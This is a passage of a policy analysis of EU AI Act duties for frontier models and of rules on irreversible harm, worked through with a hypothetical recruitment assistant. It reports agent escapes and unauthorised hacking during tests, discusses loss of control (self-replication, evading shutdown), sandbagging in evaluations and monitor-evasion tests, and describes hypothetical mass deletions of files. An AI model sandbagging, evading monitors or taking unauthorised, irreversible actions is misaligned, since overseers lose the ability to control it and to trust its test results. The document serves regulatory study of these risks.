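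Elected bodies have some control over the standards. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and its checklist includes whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether the tests are reproducible. Officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail. After the Commission cites a standard, member states and the European Parliament can object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

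Publishing the minutes and the experts' affiliations would cost little compared with drafting the standards, and it would let outsiders check the claims on both sides. The Ombudswoman also called for more openness in November 2026. But publication would not reveal the most important decision about the recruitment assistant, which is how many wrong rejections are acceptable. The draft on risk management leaves that decision to the vendor, which makes it internally, without trade unions or consumer groups taking part.

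## Duties for the most capable general-purpose models

The vendor of the recruitment assistant rents its language model from another company. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act apply to the assistant but not to the model, because the Act classifies AI systems as high-risk by their use or by the product they belong to. A general-purpose model has no single use, and without an interface and a connection to a mailbox or database, it is only a component of a system.

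A separate chapter of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that is specific to the most capable models. The vendor is unlikely to acquire these duties by adapting the model for recruitment. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

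### The threshold of 10^25 operations

According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

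A developer can estimate this figure before training begins, but can test capabilities only once there is a model. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the Act's preamble expects providers to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, because training takes so much planning. A provider above the threshold can contest the classification only with arguments about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

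Training computation is only a rough proxy for capability, and more efficient training makes it rougher. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a LessWrong forum post, the count includes the later stages of training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26.

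The disclosure matters most for laws with a threshold of 10^26 training operations, such as California's SB 53. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that such a threshold can miss capable models and that the company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The EU already uses 10^25, so a Claude model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would fall below a 10^26 threshold but be at four times the EU's.

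That margin will shrink if training keeps getting more efficient. Suppose a given level of capability takes 5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 and efficiency triples every year. The same capability would take 1.7 × 10^25 operations in 2027 and 5.6 × 10^24 in 2028, when the presumption would no longer apply.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model that was exceptional in 2026 may be ordinary by 2028. Whether this is a fault depends on the risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions that society may adapt to more advanced models. For example, companies might have fixed the software flaws that a 2026 model could find. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2026 would be just as useful to that person in 2028, and many more developers could afford to train one.

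The Act has two remedies. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when developments such as algorithmic improvements make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. But designation works only if somebody notices the model, and a developer below the threshold has less reason to draw attention to its model.

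Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former White House adviser, objected to a proposed US threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because it could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. Sacks put leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. By Kaplan's figures, some frontier models used less than a tenth of that amount, which weakens the comparison. The concern about small developers remains, because a fixed threshold covers more companies as computation gets cheaper.

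OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This would capture efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. A sensible rule would probably use the count of operations to decide which developers must run capability tests, and the test results to decide which duties apply.

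### The four duties in Article 55

A provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay
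- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an adequate level of cybersecurity

The last duty differs from the one in Article 15. The vendor of the recruitment assistant has to stop applicants from manipulating the rankings, while the company behind the language model also has to stop thieves from copying the model's parameters, usually called weights. A thief with the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards.

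Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or what result is good enough. Harmonised standards could eventually supply this detail, but the European Commission notes that the standards now in development focus on high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, a voluntary code of practice supplies it instead.

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for meeting Article 55. The developer first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks and who in the company is responsible. It must review its approach at least every 12 months, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

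The developer then identifies the risks. It must look for any that are particular to its model, and it must always assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence, meaning help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code links it to behaviour such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. A model that copied itself to an outside server to avoid being switched off would qualify, but a recruitment assistant that deleted the wrong file because of a software fault would not.

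For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and states which tiers are acceptable and why. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer decides in advance what would be too dangerous. The template framework by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also includes a heading for estimates of when future models will reach the higher tiers.

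Suppose a developer runs its model under a monitoring program that blocks forbidden actions. The developer will consider the model acceptable if, when told to get past the monitor, it succeeds in fewer than 5% of attempts. The model succeeds in three of 100 attempts, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 7.6%, so the test does not show that the true rate is below 5%. With three successes, the developer would need 153 attempts to support that claim.

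The Code partly deals with this problem by requiring a safety margin. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the margin must allow for gaps in the evaluations and for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. Developers run lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release. The Code generally calls for independent evaluators as well as the developer's own staff to take part in the full assessment, with exceptions such as for a model at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed.

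Unlike tests of CV ranking, tests for loss of control can be distorted by sandbagging, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately performs badly. In the example, three successes in 100 could mean that the model is bad at evading the monitor or that it deliberately failed 97 times. The Code tells evaluators to guard against sandbagging, but there is no standard way to prove that a model did not sandbag.

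If a risk is too high, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. The safeguards BCLP lists from the Code include filtering the training data, changing the model's behaviour and releasing the model in stages. The developer then assesses the risk again and goes ahead only if the result meets its criteria.

The developer sends the AI Office the reasoning and the results in a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market, but does not need the Office's approval before release. After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline for a first incident report runs from when the developer learns that the model was involved.

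| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines are among the most testable parts of the Code because an official can check them by comparing two dates. It is harder to establish when a developer first had good reason to believe that its model was involved.

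### Who signed and what they gain

By August 2025, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice but is still bound by Article 55. A company that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. It may use the same tests as a signatory, but it has to explain its whole approach, while a signatory can refer to a procedure the Commission has already endorsed.

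Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission describes as "unique to harmonised standards". Article 55 lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, but authorities would presume compliance only if a provider followed the standard. A provider that follows the Code therefore has no presumption to rely on if the AI Office considers its tests for loss of control inadequate.

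This difference makes sense because engineers have tested lifts for more than a century but language models for loss of control for only a few years. A presumption of conformity could protect a method that soon proves useless. Signing a code still has legal value, because the Commission must take commitments made under it into account when setting a fine.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

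The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict access to it in the EU and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher of the two figures is the limit, as it is for most breaches of the high-risk requirements.

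The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how evaluations work. Officials can ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare its model for particular questions. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market on the basis of a preliminary finding, before opening formal proceedings.

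Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on the models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

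The requests followed several incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the model had guessed passwords that it believed were within the scope of the exercise.

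Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The questions sent to leading developers cover security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. According to the European Commission, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

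Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models at that stage. On this reading, a developer could let an unreleased model hack a hospital during a test without breaching Article 55, though doing so might well break other laws.

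The Commission's best answer is that Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from development. This answer is strong for a model already on sale, or for a new version of one, because its provider clearly has duties under the Act. It is much weaker for a new model that the developer never releases. Signatories to the Code agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, but a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of the law. The first cases may therefore settle whether the Act covers loss of control during testing inside the company, when that risk is perhaps most likely to appear.

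Staffing is another limit. Stan (2026) put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and Agence Europe reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety. The Office can appoint outside experts, but it has to check their independence, including any contracts with model providers in the previous 12 months. Many of the people who know how to test these models work for the developers or are paid by them.

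### NIST and ISO/IEC guidance on generative AI

NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, applies the AI RMF to models that produce text, images and other content. It lists 12 risks, including confabulation (confident false statements) and help with chemical or biological weapons. It suggests more than 200 actions, and each organisation chooses those that suit it. The profile sets no capability tiers and does not list loss of control as a separate risk.

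Later guidance from NIST's US AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, is closer to the Code. The institute's January 2025 draft on misuse risk advises developers to estimate what harm a planned model could enable, decide how much risk they will accept, protect the weights from theft, and delay release until they can manage the risk. The draft is about people misusing models, so it largely doesn't cover a model that escapes from a test without anyone encouraging it to.

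In January 2026, the centre released draft practices for automated benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that software runs and scores. The practices cover deciding what to measure, choosing and running the benchmark, and reporting results with their uncertainty. A developer following them would report three successes in 100 attempts as a rate of 3% with a range around it. They do not cover whether 5% is a reasonable limit. Developers need this kind of statistical detail to follow the Code, which calls for rigorous evaluations but mostly leaves the statistics to them.

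ISO/IEC's work is less specific to the largest models. A developer can have its management system certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certification has the same limits as it does for the recruitment vendor. The joint committee on AI has also worked on a document about red-team testing and on amendments that add generative AI to its basic vocabulary and its description of machine learning systems. Shared terms and methods would help evaluators compare results, but they do not set the level of capability at which a developer should hold a model back.

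### Developers that set their own limits

Under the Code, the company that wants to release a model also decides how much risk is acceptable. The recruitment vendor has the same freedom under the draft risk management standard, but its mistakes affect job applicants, while a mistake about biological weapons could affect millions of people who have never used the model. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer with a strict limit may lose customers to one with a lax limit.

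CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises that developers must define the tiers in advance and in measurable terms, so that they cannot adjust the tiers to suit a particular release. In the earlier example, a developer whose model got past the monitor 8% of the time could not declare on the day of release that 10% was acceptable. But it could raise the limit in its framework to 10% in March and release the model in June. The Code requires developers to explain such changes to the AI Office but does not prohibit them.

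Defenders of the arrangement can reply, with some force, that regulators are free to challenge the limits. The AI Office receives the Model Report without waiting for a complaint, can test the model, and does not have to overcome a presumption of conformity. This puts it in a much stronger position than a national authority that learns about a bad recruitment assistant when a rejected nurse complains.

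The Office can use these powers most effectively against poor evidence. It could show that 100 attempts were too few, that the testers left out an obvious method of evading the monitor, or that the company ignored its own limit. Challenging the limit itself is harder, because to show that 5% is too high, officials would need to know how often a successful evasion leads to serious harm, and there is little experience with loss of control. They could compare developers and question the one with the most lenient limit, but if every company chose 5%, the comparison would not show whether 5% was safe.

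Timing also favours the developer. The developer may submit the Model Report to the AI Office on the day of release, and the Office may then need weeks to find a fault. The Commission can order the developer to restrict access to a model offered only through the developer's own servers, but if the weights have been published, thousands of people may already have copies that an order to withdraw the model will not delete.

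## What the texts say about irreversible harm

If the recruitment assistant deletes a file that has no backup, no later order can restore it, just as no order can recall published model weights. The AI Act, the Code of Practice, the NIST framework and the ISO/IEC standards all contain passages relevant to such losses, using words such as "irreversible", "reverse", "override" and "safe state". Most of these passages help officials decide what to regulate, require a company to report a disaster, or make sure that a person can switch the system off, and few limit what a system may do.

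ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers controllability, meaning how a person or another system can take over from an automated AI system. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the planned TS 22440 series cover functional safety, the part of a product's safety that depends on its control and protection systems working correctly.

| What the passage does | Passage | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Helps decide what to regulate | AI Act, Article 7(2)(i) and 7(3) | How easily someone can correct or reverse an outcome |
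| | Code of Practice, traits of systemic risk | Whether harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse |
| Triggers a report | AI Act, Articles 3(49)(b) and 73(3) | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| | Code of Practice, incident reports | The same disruption, when a general-purpose model is involved |
| Lets a person or program stop the system | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) | Disregarding, overriding or reversing an output |
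| | AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A stop button and a safe state |
| | AI Act, recital 75 | Automatic interruption outside set boundaries |
| | NIST AI RMF, Manage 2.4 | Superseding, disengaging or deactivating a system |
| | ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Transfer of control |
| Limits what the system may do | AI Act, Article 60(4)(k) | Reversible decisions during real-world tests |
| | NIST AI RMF, "safe" and Measure 2.6 | No danger to life, health, property or the environment; safe failure |
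| | ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 | Safety functions in and around AI systems |

ISO/IEC 23894, 42001 and 42005 deal with lasting harm through general risk and impact assessments, so the organisation doing the assessment largely decides how much weight to give permanence.

### Reversibility as a reason to regulate

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the Commission add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, a new use must fall within an area already on the list and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To judge that risk, the Commission considers, among other criteria, whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible" with the technical solutions available. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible.

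Under this last rule, if an employer's ranking discriminated against applicants with disabilities, the law treats the outcome as hard to reverse, even though the employer can usually rerun the ranking. The rule is cautious, but it makes the criterion less informative, because nearly every use that the Commission might add to the list threatens health, safety or rights, so the criterion will usually produce the same result.

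The Commission also considers these criteria when it removes a use from the list under paragraph 3 of *Article 7*. In both cases the criterion guides the Commission's decision and imposes no requirement on the vendor. Recruitment is already a high-risk use, and the vendor of the assistant never has to show that the assistant's actions are reversible.

The Code of Practice lists traits that can contribute to a systemic risk, such as harm that spreads quickly, sets off further harm, or is difficult or impossible to reverse. A developer that finds the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse has a reason to assess the risk more closely, but it may still release the model if it judges the risk acceptable.

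### Reporting irreversible damage

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

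Among the outcomes that make an incident reportable, only disruption to infrastructure has to be irreversible. If an AI system caused a three-day power cut and the operator then fully restored the network, the power cut would probably not qualify as an infrastructure incident, but it would still be reportable if somebody died.

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the same reporting deadlines for providers of high-risk systems as the Code sets for these outcomes, from two days for irreversible disruption of infrastructure to 15 days for most others. The two-day limit also applies to a widespread infringement, which harms people in several member states. The provider must then investigate and correct the problem. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could make the cause harder to establish.

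The Act does not define "irreversible", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives examples. Several involve damage that could eventually be repaired. Damage to a power substation that would take years to replace counts, as does the destruction of specialised equipment that is not readily available. So does the loss of essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, "that cannot be reliably restored or reconstructed". If a provider cannot tell within two days whether the damage is permanent, it should send an initial report anyway.

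The example of essential records shows that deleting data can be an irreversible disruption, but only if the loss disrupts critical infrastructure. A hospital that loses its patient data may be unable to treat people safely, while one that loses its archive of job applicants can carry on treating patients.

The draft sets a higher threshold for infringements of fundamental rights, which would be reportable only if they "significantly" interfere with those rights "on a large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The loss of one applicant's interview notes would probably not be reportable, even if she needed them for a lawsuit and nobody could recreate them.

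For damage to property, one factor in the draft is whether the owner can restore the property to its former state. The draft also suggests that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The 5% threshold can be applied to a car but not to an archive of CVs, which has no purchase price. The passage on property does not mention data.

*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vaguer about seriousness than the OECD, whose definitions the Act partly follows. The OECD classes any disruption of critical infrastructure as an AI incident, and a serious and irreversible disruption as a serious AI incident. The Act has only the second category, so a provider does not have to report a smaller disruption that might have warned others of a larger one.

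EU medical device law goes further. Its definition of an incident includes "any undesirable side-effect", as the European Commission notes in the draft guidance. The law also requires manufacturers to minimise side effects and show that they are acceptable when weighed against the benefits. The AI Act has no equivalent rule. Copying the medical wording would not protect an archive, because a medical side effect usually means harm to a patient. But the law is a precedent for regulating side effects without listing each one in advance.

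According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the duty to report has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, however, and the rule that makes recruitment systems high-risk applies only from 2 December 2027. A vendor of recruitment systems could plausibly argue that it has nothing to report until then.

For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Code sets the reporting deadlines described earlier. actlegal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that developers must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If the damage is permanent, "resolved" can only mean that the developer has stopped it getting worse.

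Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

NIST cannot require organisations to report incidents, but it is working on how they should handle them. It held a workshop on the subject in May 2026 (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The resulting report covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as cyberattacks, so it is relevant to an assistant that deletes an archive without anyone attacking it. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to cybersecurity incident response, and to clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies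 train and evaluate AI agents.

### Stopping a system and reversing its output

Human oversight is meant to prevent damage, while reports come only after it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar. *Article 14* requires both abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".

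A recruiter can reverse a ranking by moving an applicant back up the list, but if the assistant has deleted the applicant's file, the recruiter needs a copy to restore it. An authority could reasonably argue that Article 14 therefore requires the vendor to keep deleted files for a few weeks before destroying them. The vendor has a good counterargument, because the article uses "or" between "override" and "reverse", so a system that lets recruiters override its decisions may comply even if they cannot reverse them.

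A stop button works only while the damage is still happening. Suppose the archive holds 20,000 files and the assistant deletes 50 per second. If a recruiter notices after two minutes and takes another 30 seconds to press the button, 7,500 files are gone and 12,500 remain. After 6 minutes and 40 seconds, every file is gone. If the assistant deletes everything with one database command, the recruiter will almost certainly be too late to stop it.

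The Act does not define a safe state either. For a lift, it might mean standing still with the brakes on, but for the recruitment assistant it depends on the task. If a recruiter stops the assistant after it has sent 150 of 300 rejection emails, the other 150 applicants do not know they have been rejected. The vendor has to decide in advance what the assistant should do with unfinished work, and test that it does so.

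An automatic stop can react much faster than a recruiter. Recital 75 of the Act, quoted in AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), gives the example of a system that interrupts its own operation when it detects anomalies or leaves "certain predetermined boundaries". The vendor could make the assistant halt if it tries to delete more than 100 files in an hour, which would limit the loss to 100 files. But a recital explains the law and creates no duty. Article 15(4) likewise says only that robustness measures "may include" backup or fail-safe plans.

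AESIA also defines reachability, which concerns the states an AI agent can bring about through a series of actions. These states may be goals or "failure states to avoid". If an empty archive were defined as a failure state, the vendor could test whether any sequence of actions leads to it. This is close to a limit on side effects, but AESIA's guide is not binding.

The NIST outcome Manage 2.4 resembles Article 14. The organisation should have ways to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, and the people responsible for doing so should know that it is their job. Clear responsibility is useful because a stop button does little good if nobody is on duty to press it. Manage 2.4 does not require the organisation to restore what the system has destroyed.

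ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers how well people can observe a system's state and how control passes from the system to them, including the cost of the transfer. Observation matters because a recruiter cannot stop a deletion that never appears on the screen. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight and ISO/IEC 25870 on the data to include in incident reports as still in development.

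### Functional safety and its failure rates

Engineers in functional safety already use numerical limits on failure. The field's basic standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a protection system that has to act only occasionally, the levels set these limits on the average probability that it fails when needed:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed |
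|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 |

ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses how this approach applies to AI. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. The second arrangement suits the recruitment assistant best. The vendor could place an ordinary program between the language model and the database to block any attempt to delete more than 100 files. Engineers can analyse a short program far more thoroughly than they can analyse a language model.

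Suppose the assistant attempts a wrongful mass deletion on one night in 1,000, and the program fails to block one attempt in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the archive is lost on one night in a million. But they might not be independent, because the assistant and the program could both read the retention date from the same corrupted field and treat every file as expired.

Functional safety covers injury and damage to health, property or the environment, and engineers developed it mainly for physical equipment. No rule requires a recruitment vendor to meet a safety integrity level. TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements. The TS 22440 series was still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

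### Reversible decisions during tests

One passage in the AI Act does make reversibility a condition of running a system. It applies when a provider tests a high-risk system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market, outside the supervised test programmes that the Act calls regulatory sandboxes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, the rules cover Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, and products under Section A of Annex I. Point (k) of Mishcon's *Article 60* requires that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions can be "effectively reversed and disregarded".

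If the vendor tests its assistant on 400 real applicants, it could meet this condition by holding every rejection email until a recruiter has reviewed it. Sending the emails immediately and apologising later would be riskier, since some apologies would come too late to undo the harm.

The condition no longer applies once the assistant is on sale, so the law requires reversible decisions for 400 applicants in a test but not for two million applicants afterwards. Lawmakers have a reason to treat the test more strictly, since it exposes people to a system that nobody has yet shown to comply with the Act. Articles 9 to 15 are supposed to protect people after the sale, but a compliant system can still delete the wrong file, and the loss is as permanent as it would be in a test.

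The wording also fits AI agents poorly, because "predictions, recommendations or decisions" are outputs and deleting a file is an action. The text does not settle whether the deletion is covered, but an authority could treat it as a decision that the assistant has carried out. That is probably the better reading, because otherwise an agent's most harmful actions would fall outside the condition.

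The same article gives people in a test the right to withdraw and to request "immediate and permanent deletion" of their personal data. The vendor therefore has to keep the assistant's decisions reversible but must also be able to delete some data irreversibly. A general ban on irreversible actions would conflict with this right and with the GDPR's duty of erasure.

The 2026 amendment added a separate article on real-world tests of products under Section B of Annex I, which include cars, aircraft and now machinery. Member states that allow such tests must adopt their own frameworks. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, these frameworks must apply points (d) to (j) of Article 60(4). They do not have to include point (k) on reversibility, even though mistakes by these products can be especially hard to undo. Lawmakers may have left it out because nobody can reverse a vehicle's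 braking after the fact. The frameworks must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

### Whether the general duties are enough

One can argue that the Act needs no special rule on irreversible harm. Article 9 already requires providers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and risk includes the severity of harm. A permanent injury is usually more severe than a temporary one, so a competent provider will treat it as worse. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects property and the right to an effective remedy in court, so destroying an applicant's evidence could threaten a fundamental right. A special rule might even distract providers from serious but reversible harm, such as months of wrongful rejections.

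These arguments are strongest when the loss affects a person. Suppose an AI system in a laboratory erases the only copy of ten years of soil measurements, which belonged to the company using the system. Nobody is injured or discriminated against. The company could claim a right to property, but it is doubtful that lawmakers meant Article 9 to protect businesses from losing their own files.

Other parts of the Act make the broad reading harder to defend. The definition of a serious incident lists serious harm to property separately from fundamental rights, and the amended definition of a safety component, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, refers to "the health and safety of persons or property". Lawmakers usually mentioned property when they wanted to cover it, and Articles 9 and 14 do not mention it. A provider may therefore have to report serious harm to property under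 Article 73 without having had a clear duty to consider that harm beforehand.

NIST includes property in its definition of "safe", so an organisation that follows the framework should consider valuable data from the start, though it still sets its own risk tolerance. The draft standard prEN 18228 takes a middle position. It covers lost data only where the loss affects people's health, safety or rights, which probably leaves out the soil measurements.

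### A small chance, repeated

A general assessment can also understate permanent harm if it considers only one use of the system. Suppose the assistant clears expired records every night, with a 0.1% chance each time of permanently destroying the archive. If p is the chance of loss per use and n is the number of uses, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − (1 − p)^n

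For 1,000 nights, that is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

| Number of uses | Chance of at least one permanent loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Over a thousand nights, which is less than three years, the employer should expect to restore the archive about once if it has a backup. Without one, it will more likely than not lose everything.

The vendor's position is worse because it has many customers. If 500 employers run the assistant every night, one loses its archive every two nights on average. If the vendor took the full 15 days to report the first loss and did not warn its customers in the meantime, seven or eight more would lose their archives, compared with about one if it took two days.

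To keep the chance of a loss over 1,000 nights below 5%, the vendor would have to reduce the nightly chance to about 1 in 19,500. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take about 58,400 tests without a failure. A backup would reduce the risk further with less work. If the employer can restore the archive 99 times out of 100, the chance of permanent loss falls to 1 in 100,000 per night, or about 1% over 1,000 nights, assuming the assistant cannot also delete the backup.

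Article 9 does not specify whether a provider should judge the risk per use, per year or over the system's life, so it could truthfully describe the same fault as a 0.1% risk per use or a 63% risk over 1,000 uses. Under Article 27, a public hospital that assesses how the assistant affects fundamental rights must describe how long and how often it intends to use the assistant, but it does not have to calculate the total risk over that period.

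### Scoring reversibility separately

Human rights assessments commonly treat reversibility as a separate factor. The 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights base the severity of a harm on how grave it is (scale), how many people it affects (scope) and whether it can be remedied. HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI systems that the Council of Europe adopted in 2024, uses scale, scope, reversibility and probability.

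The separation can change the priorities. In the following invented example, 5 is the worst score.

| | 500 mistaken rejections, corrected the next day | Permanent loss of one applicant's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 1 | 4 |
| Scope | 4 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 2.0 | 3.3 |

An assessor who gave each harm a single score might rate both "medium", because one affects many people slightly and the other affects one person badly. With separate scores, the assessor can see that the second harm needs attention beforehand, since nobody can correct it later. Averaging those scores still hides some of this by turning a 5 into a 3.3. The UN's guidance on the principles addresses the problem by accepting that one factor alone can make a harm severe.

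The scores still depend on judgment. Two assessors could disagree about whether to give the loss of evidence a 3 or a 5 for scale. They are less likely to disagree about reversibility, because they can check whether a copy exists and try to restore it. The AI Act does not require such scores, but providers may use them in their risk management.

### If the assistant deletes the applicant archive

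In the first hypothetical case, the assistant misreads a date and deletes the employer's archive of 20,000 applicants, which has no backup. In the second, it deletes only the interview notes of the applicant who is suing the employer. The table assumes that the AI Act's high-risk duties already apply.

| Passage | Whole archive | One applicant's notes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Covered if the loss was foreseeable and threatens rights | Same |
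| AI Act, Article 14 | A stop button helps only during the deletion | Almost certainly too late |
| AI Act, Article 60(4)(k) | Relevant only in a test before the sale | Same |
| AI Act, Article 73, infrastructure | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 73, fundamental rights | Arguable | Probably not |
| AI Act, Article 73, property | Doubtful | Very doubtful |
| NIST AI RMF | Covered, but voluntary | Covered, but voluntary |
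| Product Liability Directive | Not for the employer | Probably not |
| GDPR, Articles 32 and 33 | Yes | Yes |

Article 9 is the best basis in the AI Act for a case against the vendor. The assistant's job includes deleting records, so the vendor can foresee that it will sometimes delete the wrong ones. An authority could ask the vendor how it tested for wrong deletions and what threshold it chose. If the vendor had neither a test nor a threshold, it would be in breach, even though Article 9 does not mention deletion.

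The duty to report is less certain. Losing 20,000 people's data breaks a law that protects a fundamental right, and does so on a large scale. But under the draft guidance, the interference with that right must also be significant, and many of the applicants may never have needed the files again.

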